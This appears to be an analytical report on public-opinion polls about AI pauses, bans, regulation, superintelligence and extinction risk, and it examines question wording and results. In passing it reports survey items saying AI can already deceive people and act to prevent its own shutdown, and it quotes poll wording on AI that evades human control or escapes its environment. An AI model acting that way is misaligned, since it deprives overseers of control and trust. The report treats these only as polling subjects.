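Fox News gave a reason for each approach but did not explicitly state a drawback of either. Voters who chose careful development had to infer that China might move ahead as a result, and they could reasonably assume that a careful country would keep its lead. Voters could also want AI developed both carefully and rapidly, but the question did not offer that answer. The result is good evidence that most voters still support caution when China is mentioned, but weak evidence that they would accept falling behind.

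The "too fast" results give another reason to doubt that these questions measure willingness to make real sacrifices. If they did, support for the slower option should be lower than the share who think AI is moving too fast, because some people who dislike the pace would not give anything up to change it. But it is higher, at 77% and about 80%, compared with 63% to 71% for "too fast" in the 2026 polls. Even if everyone who found the pace too fast had chosen the slower option, at least 6 points of the 77% would have to come from people who did not find it too fast. This is probably because both questions made people choose between two options, and many who were content with the pace or unsure about it chose the one that sounded more prudent.

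The two polls also disagree about age. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) preferred going slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, the youngest adults. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to prefer a slower pace. The samples differed, but the results may also differ because the questions set a slower pace against different benefits. Older people may be fairly relaxed about waiting for breakthroughs and more worried about China. If so, there is no single level of support for slowing down, and each result holds only for the trade-off that the pollster described.

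When a later Fox News poll asked voters to rank two goals for AI policy, most put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, May 2026). The question was not about speed, and ranking innovation second is easier than giving up one of its specific benefits.

Pollsters could set a harder test by naming a loss that people care about and its rough size. For example, they could ask whether to slow AI down even if new medical treatments would arrive several years later. Most people in Annenberg's polling expected AI to help medical research, so this would be a more difficult choice than one involving competition with China. Slightly fewer than half of adults in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll rated that competition a highly important government priority for AI, so it may not be the best example.

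## Pausing, banning and setting conditions on more powerful AI

Someone who wants AI to slow down could support a six-month halt, a permanent ban on the most powerful systems, or just safety rules that take companies time to meet. These are different policies, but headline writers often call any of them a "pause" or a "ban".

| Policy | What the law would do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited pause | Halt some AI development for a fixed period, such as six months | On a set date |
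| Conditional ban | Forbid stronger systems until someone shows that they are safe | When someone shows it, which may never happen |
| Permanent ban | Forbid a certain kind of AI for good | Only if legislators repeal it |
| Required safeguards | Allow development, but make companies meet safety rules | No set end |

Most polling on time-limited pauses dates from 2023, when pollsters tried several wordings of the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. Recent questions are mostly about conditional bans, even when pollsters call them pauses. In its 2025 survey, for instance, FLI asked about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI that would last until the technology was proven safe, which might never happen.

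In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combines several of these policies. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause would end once the rules existed, even if researchers had not shown stronger AI to be safe, so it could be much shorter than a conditional ban.

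Required safeguards can also come close to a conditional ban. If the rules demand that a model cannot escape human control, and no company can guarantee that, the safeguards will stop development too. (Bans on sentient AI, which a few surveys ask about, depend on whether a system has feelings, not on how capable it is.)

### Standards, a ban or no regulation

In its June 2026 poll, AIPI offered likely voters three approaches to regulation, two at a time. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements, and users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures against bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The "ban" would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until further research proved such systems safe. AIPI calls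 this "an outright ban" in its charts, although it is conditional.

| Choice | All | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |

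Majority votes on pairs of options rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation third, and the order is the same in all three political groups. Standards beat both alternatives, and the ban beats no regulation. Pairwise votes do not always produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

In this poll, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when standards were available. Someone could truthfully report either figure, since the ban was worded the same way both times. The ban was the only restriction voters could choose when the alternative was no regulation, but most people preferred standards when they were available.

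The three results also allow an estimate of how many people like each approach best, if people see the approaches as a scale of strictness with standards in the middle. Those who like the ban best would then prefer standards to no regulation, and those who like no regulation best would prefer standards to a ban. This would mean that 21% like the ban best, since that share chose it over standards, and 8% like no regulation best, since that share chose it over standards. The 78% who chose standards over no regulation would include the 21% who like the ban best, leaving 57% who like standards best.

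| Favourite approach | Estimated share | Their choice between a ban and no regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | 57% | 42 points ban, 9 points no regulation, the rest not sure |
| A ban | 21% | All ban |
| No regulation | 8% | All no regulation |
| Not sure | 14% | Not sure |

The estimate predicts that 65% would choose standards over the ban, combining the 57% who like standards best with the 8% who like no regulation best. The actual figure was 66%. By this estimate, two thirds of the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation would rather have had standards. AIPI similarly concluded that the result looks like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The estimate also suggests that people who want standards would mostly accept a ban if they could not get them, by 42 points to 9.

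The wording probably increased support for standards. That option named two frightening dangers, said standards would address them, and mentioned no drawback. The no-regulation option also excused the makers of AI from responsibility for illegal activity, which could put off someone who dislikes new rules but thinks companies should answer for their products. AIPI's report says that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but none of these three options contained an argument against regulation. If the question had said that standards would delay useful products, their lead might have been smaller, though at 78 to 8 it could have shrunk a lot without disappearing.

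### The same pattern with data centres

AIPI ran a parallel set of choices about data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI. Respondents preferred a ban on new data centres in their community to data centres with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose guardrails. Respondents preferred data centres with guardrails to data centres without them by 73% to 6%.

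Support for the ban fell 19 points here, compared with 42 in the choices about AI regulation, and 38% still preferred it to guardrails. One likely reason is that the guardrails covered AI systems and job protections but not electricity bills, water or noise, so people who objected to a data centre for those reasons had little cause to switch. The 9-point lead for guardrails is also much less certain than the lead for AI standards. It only just exceeds the margin of error, which is 4.2 points for a single share but about 8 points for the gap between two shares. Democrats split evenly, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%.

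In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 citizens about new data centres in their area, without offering guardrails as an alternative. It found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. The 49% falls between AIPI's two figures for support for a ban, but people can oppose construction without wanting to prohibit it, and AIPI did not offer a neutral answer.

### Statements about keeping control

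In the same June poll, AIPI asked voters whether they agreed with three statements about control.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |

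Democrats and Republicans were never more than five points apart. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less supportive, but 74% favored an off switch.

Respondents were asked to agree or disagree with statements that mentioned no drawbacks. They did not have to consider what a guaranteed off switch would involve or whether engineers know how to build one. The statement about Congress also combines a claim about the risk with a demand, so neither answer is accurate for someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it.

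The statement about smarter-than-human AI is close to a conditional ban, yet only 21% of the same voters chose a conditional ban over standards. At least 61% therefore agreed with the statement without choosing the ban. Some may want to forbid only AI smarter than humans, not everything stronger than today's systems. Others may think companies should hold back without wanting a law to make them. Many probably agreed because the statement sounded sensible and came with no alternative.

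In February 2026, FLI asked likely voters to choose between two positions. One was that AI must stay under human control and have a dependable off-switch. The other was that AI should run more independently because mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems. Respondents preferred the first by 77% to 11%. Most therefore supported human control even when given an argument against it, although few people would find greater independence for AI an attractive alternative.

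In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour and 9% opposed. Slower development was hardly a drawback for many respondents, because 77% of those polled said elsewhere in the survey that companies should slow down or stop.

### What counts as superintelligence

"Superintelligence" has no settled meaning, and many people have barely heard of the idea. In a 2024 poll by Public First, 40% of British adults said they did not know that leading AI companies were trying to create it. If a question does not define the word, one respondent may picture a better chatbot and another a machine that takes over the world, so the percentage combines views on two different things.

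Definitions of artificial superintelligence vary widely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the bill as covering programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. That description is much narrower, since it would allow a system that only matches human cognition and doesn't resist being shut down, which the summary's definition would ban.

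FLI's autumn 2025 survey, for which Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults, shows how much such differences can matter. Respondents read descriptions of two levels of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients or drafting contracts. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", for example by inventing new technologies and improving themselves. Respondents then said whether and how each should be developed.

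| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |
| Group that Bryson Gillette calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Support for a permanent ban was almost twice as high for superhuman AI as for expert-level AI. The Sanders–Casar definition would cover both, so a poll about superhuman AI overstates support for banning everything the bill covers.

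FLI gave the most prominence to the 64% of respondents who thought superhuman AI should either wait until it is safe or never exist. This figure fairly measures opposition to building it now, but it combines support for a conditional ban with support for a permanent one, and fewer than half of the 64% wanted the permanent ban. The survey also found that 64% supported an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe. This result came from a separate question, in which people rated several approaches one by one and could support contradictory policies. Some evidently did, because 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, yet the approach that group supported most was slow and heavily regulated development.

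Besides defining terms, the descriptions told respondents that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks" while supporters promise "enormous benefits". Respondents also rated a list of benefits and a list of risks, and found the two about equally persuasive. Solving major scientific challenges was called a good reason to develop superhuman AI by 67%, and possible human extinction a good reason not to by 66%. The survey was reasonably balanced in this respect, but its results describe people who, unlike most of the public, had just read a short briefing.

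Bryson Gillette also reported that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Of those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI to wait or never exist, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and someone alarmed about AI for any reason would be more likely to give those answers. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than others to want development to continue.

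### Polls on banning superintelligence

Most polls on this subject present a single proposal, and most of them find majority support. In February 2026, FLI asked likely voters whether developing superintelligence should be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The question did not define superintelligence. Forty-five percent agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. Only 14% were not sure about a neighbouring statement on shutdown mechanisms. More people may have been unsure about the ban because they did not know what superintelligence was, or because they knew but found a ban harder to judge than shutdown mechanisms.

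In September, Data for Progress asked just over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The poll doesn't show how many people wanted a permanent ban, because the proposal combined one with a temporary pause, and a voter who liked the pause but had doubts about the ban could reasonably have said yes.

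*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a lower figure from a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters conducted later that month. The survey defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion", and 58% opposed companies building it. Opposing it is also a weaker position than supporting a ban, since people dislike many things they would not make illegal.

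British results are similar. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults from January 2025, in which 60% supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, paid for the poll (Perrigo, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, 2025). More people, 75%, wanted to prohibit AI that could escape its environment, which suggests that dangerous behaviour worries people more than ability does. Support was highest, at 87%, for a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

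Polls also found majorities like these in 2023. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* described a YouGov poll for AIPI, and in ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 60% of British respondents supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but there is no sign of a large change since then.

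Support for stopping AI development is much lower when people can choose something milder. In its September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Quinnipiac's "stop" option was also fairly mild, since evaluating whether a system is safe is easier than proving that it is.

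| Poll | Restriction | Milder restriction on offer? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | No | 69% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | No | 68% |
| ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | No | 60% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | None named (opposition to companies building superintelligent AI) | No | 58% |
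| FLI, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Yes, wait until it is safe | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Yes, slow down | 30% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Ban AI stronger than today's until it is proven safe | Yes, required standards | 21% |

The restrictions in the table differ, and those in the AIPI and Quinnipiac polls would affect far more than superintelligence. Even so, support is at least 58% on every question that offered no milder option and at most 30% on every question that did. Most people will accept a ban on superintelligence if a pollster proposes one, but it is the first choice of perhaps a fifth to a third.

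### Whether creating AI is wrong

A University of Wisconsin survey provides further evidence that there is no general wish to prohibit AI. In October 2025, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults how far they agreed with several moral statements on a seven-point scale. The figures below group the three degrees of agreement together, and likewise the three degrees of disagreement.

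| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Given the potential benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |

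About half of respondents rejected the view that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and roughly a quarter accepted it. The true share who accept it may be smaller, since some people agree with almost any statement. Rejecting this view doesn't necessarily mean wanting AI companies to press ahead. Respondents split almost evenly on whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, and more disagreed than agreed that there is a duty to take advantage of it.

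These answers are also compatible with support for banning superintelligence. Eom and colleagues described AI to respondents with examples such as self-driving cars, face recognition in photo applications and music recommendations. A person can see nothing wrong with any of those and still want to ban a machine more intelligent than any human. In the same survey, 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. So at least a third of respondents expected AI to cross such boundaries but did not agree that creating it was wrong.

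## Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction

Campaigners for a pause or a ban often argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and pollsters have asked people whether they agree. In 2023 alone, the results for Americans ranged from 4% to 86%. The range is wide mainly because pollsters asked about four different things: whether a catastrophe is possible, whether it is likely, whether people worry about it, and whether AI is more dangerous than other threats.

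People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe do not necessarily expect one. For example, a voter might see a one-in-fifty chance that a badly tested AI system will black out half the country in her lifetime, but rarely think about it and consider nuclear war a much greater danger. She would say yes if a pollster asked whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but no if asked whether one was likely, whether she worried about it, or whether AI was the greatest threat to humanity. A headline about people who "believe AI could cause a catastrophe" would include her, though many readers would take it to mean that she expects one.

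### AIPI's "catastrophic event"

The best-known figure of this kind comes from AIPI's July 2023 poll, in which more than 80% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event". AI Impacts recorded that 28% called this extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. The other 7% were presumably unsure.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) gives two totals in its press release, 83% and 86%. The 86% is almost certainly right, because the three "likely" answers add up to it. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because each of the three numbers can be off by at most half a point, so the true total is between 84.5% and 87.5%. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and the Washington Examiner both printed 86%. The 83% may be a mistake, but AIPI still had it on its home page, without a date, in November 2026.

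Even the correct figure is a poor measure of how many people expect a catastrophe. The word "could" refers only to possibility, and the answer scale did little to separate possible from likely because three of the four listed answers were degrees of "likely". Dana, with her one chance in fifty, would have had to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely", and the second is false. The share who chose "extremely" or "very" likely, 53%, is a better estimate of how many people thought a catastrophe probable.

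The University of Oxford's 2018 survey asked separately how likely global risks were and how much damage they would do. GovAI's *Appendix B*, which contains the questionnaire, defines "somewhat likely" as a 60% to 80% chance and "very unlikely" as less than 5%. Respondents rated the damage on a scale from "minimal" to "catastrophic".

AIPI did not define "catastrophic" in its statement, so one voter may have pictured a stock market crash and another the end of humanity. It also set no time limit. The word "accidentally" should exclude a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, but some respondents may not have noticed it.

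AIPI's release also said that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, voters were asked how concerned they were about such a threat, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. Axios repeated the result as a belief, while the Washington Examiner correctly described it as worry.

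### YouGov's extinction questions in 2023

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that respondents had just answered a question about pausing AI research that quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The question also assumed that AI could end humanity.

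YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens days later, with the pause question moved after the ones about extinction. Respondents first said how likely humanity was to end within various periods, and how concerned they were about that, whatever the cause. They then rated AI alongside eight other possible causes. The 10% who thought it impossible for AI to end the human race were not asked how concerned they were about it. Despite these changes, the result was again 46%.

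| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | Between 44% and 62% |
| Climate change | 52% | Between 44% and 62% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | Between 44% and 62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

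AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of human extinction for concern, but only seventh for likelihood. The difference between concern and perceived likelihood was clearest for an act of God. At least 20% of respondents thought it likely to end humanity but were not concerned about it. Many of them may be religious people who expect the end of the world and do not dread it.

Before YouGov named any cause, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race. That was 23 points lower than the figure for nuclear weapons and slightly lower than the 46% for AI. The general figure should have been the highest in the poll, since anyone concerned about a specific cause of extinction has a reason to be concerned about extinction. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes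 it. The explanation is plausible, although concern is not quite the same as probability. A named cause may give people something to picture, and some may become concerned only then. The 46% therefore measures concern after a pollster had mentioned AI and extinction together, and fewer people probably had that concern beforehand.

The second poll dropped the leading question about a pause but was still subject to this effect. Some of its other results are also hard to take literally. For instance, 18% of respondents said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years.

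Among frequent users of AI, 63% were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used it. This is surprising, because regular users tend to be more positive about AI. Age may partly explain the difference. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The younger adults were also more concerned about extinction from any cause.

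### How likely people think extinction is

YouGov's question about likelihood had no time limit, so people could answer "likely" while thinking of the distant future. The same month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults about fixed periods. Of these, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

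Rethink Priorities also criticised the question about concern, because a person who answers "very concerned" could mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. To measure anxiety, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about negative effects of any kind from AI. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all.

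Survey respondents might hide a belief that AI will cause human extinction for fear of seeming irrational. Rethink Priorities checked for this by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. A few people may have hidden their belief, but respondents may equally have overestimated how worried others were.

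In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked another 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero.

Even the median depends heavily on the answer format. When Public First offered six options for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, the median was 1%, the third-lowest option. People with no number in mind often choose an option near the middle of a list, and a blank box for a percentage gives them no such guide.

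AI Impacts argued that people's true estimate must be well below 15%, because they consider several other dangers greater. Some arithmetic supports this. If people gave AI and four other independent threats a 15% chance each, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be

1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

Yet only 51% of YouGov's respondents thought the human race even somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. This is a good reason not to quote 15% or 26% as the public's forecast, though it does not show that 1% is correct, because people's estimates are not necessarily consistent with one another.

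### Results from 2025 and 2026

YouGov has asked its question about AI and extinction several times. The November 2023 result is from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, and the two 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

| YouGov poll | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
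|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| April 2023, second poll | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | Not listed | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |

The fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be chance. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain, since it is only slightly more than chance could produce in samples of this size. Concern about extinction was no higher in June 2025 than two years earlier, although the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society had grown from 35% to 47% in YouGov's polls. Most of that new pessimism therefore seems to be about other harms.

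In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens a broader version of the question, about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and found 41% concerned and 45% not. Since "a technology" could also mean nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, this figure should if anything be higher than the one for AI alone. But as in 2023, people seem no more concerned about a broad danger than about a specific one.

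Other recent polls use vaguer words than "extinction" and get higher figures. In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Their article uses "worry" for the national figure but "believe" for the figures for Democrats (60%) and Republicans (53%). Someone who expects AI to make people lazy and lonely, but not to kill everyone, could also say yes.

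In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 adults for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) shows that the question gave examples ranging from developing nuclear weapons to blackmailing users. Because these include harms short of catastrophe, the claim is weaker than AIPI's, yet fewer people agreed with it. The two-year gap and AIPI's use of a voter sample may explain some of the difference. The answer options probably matter too, because Bullfinch's respondents could say only yes, no or unsure, while AIPI's had three ways to say "likely".

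The word "harm" is even broader. CBS News put the question "Will AI harm humans?" in the headline of its September 2026 poll, but a person who says yes may be thinking only of unemployment.

In May and June 2026, the American online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This is much lower than the 44% YouGov found in 2023, but the difference is not good evidence of a trend, because the pollsters worded the question differently and interviewed different populations.

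Even 27% may be too high, because many people seem willing to call almost any future "likely" when a pollster describes it. Android Central (2025) reported that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Four months later, in YouGov's survey about technology, 19% said a technology was already more intelligent than people and 46% said one probably would be eventually. Those shares add up to 126%, so about a quarter of Americans would agree with both views, unless many people changed their minds between the two polls or were thinking of some technology other than AI.

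### AI compared with other threats

Few people choose AI when they have to pick among causes of extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI, the fewest for any of the five options. In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes from a longer list.

| Most likely causes of human extinction, August 2025 | All | Democrats | Republicans |
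|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 17% | 17% |

Respondents could choose up to three answers in 2025 but only one in 2023, so the rise from 4% to 16% does not mean that fear of AI quadrupled. The limit on choices also affects the party figures, because a Democrat who chose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic could not also choose AI.

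In Public First's March 2023 poll, 56% of adults were worried about AI as a danger over the next 50 years, but it ranked sixth of seven dangers. Only 28% saw a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown of civilisation, which placed it last of the seven.

Most people agree that the risk deserves attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That summer, 55% of adults agreed with it in a YouGov poll and 59% in a Rethink Priorities poll, as did 70% of voters in an AIPI poll. Respondents could agree without believing that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war and without ranking any other problem lower.

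### Catastrophe and nearer harms

More people worry about what AI is doing to society now than about extinction. Each row of this table compares answers from a single poll, so differences between samples cannot explain the gaps.

| Poll | Extinction or threat to humanity | Nearer harms |
|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 56% | 65% expect AI to spread more false information |
| YouGov, June 2025, "very concerned" only | 16% | 63% deepfakes, 50% dependence on technology, 49% loss of creativity and drive |
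| YouGov, February–March 2026, technology in general | 41% | 84% misinformation, 83% privacy, 79% children's development |

People also think nearer-term harms are more likely than extinction. In March 2026, 70% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, and in a YouGov poll soon afterwards, 64% expected fewer jobs. Both figures are more than double the 27% who thought extinction was likely in The Argument's poll. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July survey, 51% expected AI to make news and information online less accurate.

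People may rank extinction below deepfakes because they doubt it will happen, rather than because they consider it less serious. Deepfakes already exist, so someone can be very concerned about them without making any forecast. Concern about extinction requires believing in a chain of events that most people have never thought through.

In June 2025, 35% of American workers were concerned that they would lose their jobs or have their hours reduced because of AI, while 43% of all adult citizens were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Workers can judge whether a chatbot could do their jobs, but few people have a comparable way to judge the risk of extinction. "Somewhat concerned" may also be an easy answer to a question about the whole human race. When YouGov asked people about their feelings toward AI in spring 2026, only 23% chose "scared".

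### Whether warnings of catastrophe move people

When AIPI began in 2023, it said most public discussion was about jobs and that it would focus on catastrophe and extinction. It expected politicians to respond to voters' concern. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, is more sceptical. He thinks a danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives.

Jain's poll gives him some support. Just 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought AI extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction considered at least two other issues more important. The title's claim that they "don't care" goes too far, since voters can care about a danger and still put the cost of living first, or think politicians can do nothing about it. The poll also found that voters opposed banning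 automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. This suggests that visible effects may matter more, although those two industries differ from the others in many ways.

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, people's daily worry about AI depended more on whether they expected it to do more harm than good than on whether they expected extinction. The researchers suggested that people can imagine losing a job more easily than the end of humanity. By early June, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the share who worried little or not at all had fallen only from 72% to 68%, though a few days of news is a weak test of the statement's effect.

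Warnings may have more effect on which policies people support. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause on AI research. The belief may not have caused the support, since a general distrust of technology could produce both. Two thirds of adults in FLI's 2025 survey called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But in YouGov's second 2023 poll, quoting the open letter's warning of "profound risks" raised support for a pause by only four points, a difference small enough to be chance. A better test would randomly give some people a message about extinction and others one about jobs, then compare their policy views and voting priorities.

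Opinion could also change quickly if something went wrong. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters. If they are right, the low priority that people give AI in today's polls is a poor guide to how they would react after a serious accident.

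## Support for government regulation of AI

In YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), a March survey of adult citizens, 79% wanted more regulation of the AI industry. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 59% of likely voters supported letting government experts test advanced models before release. In a May survey of adults by CBS News (2026), 32% thought government policy would make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways.

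These results are compatible because YouGov asked about regulation in general, AIPI about one rule, and CBS about confidence in the government. A person can want more regulation but dislike a particular proposal, or support a proposal but expect officials to enforce it badly.

### More regulation in general

In October 2026, 66% of respondents told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. If the October sample was about as large as December's 1,000 voters, chance alone could produce a change of four points or slightly more, so the rise is probably real but may be small. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love AI.

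In a YouGov poll, AI ranked first among 45 industries in the share of respondents who wanted more regulation, so a general preference for regulation does not explain these results. Each respondent rated 25 of the industries. Of the 683 people who rated AI, 59% wanted much more regulation and 20% wanted somewhat more. Social media had the next highest total, at 69%, while "technology" as a whole got 53%.

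*National AI Toplines* (2025), a November poll of 2,257 likely voters by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, then asked the same question about business in general.

| More worried that the government will | AI, all voters | AI, Republicans | Business, all voters | Business, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
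| Not regulate enough | 68% | 62% | 44% | 25% |
| Regulate too much | 21% | 24% | 45% | 61% |

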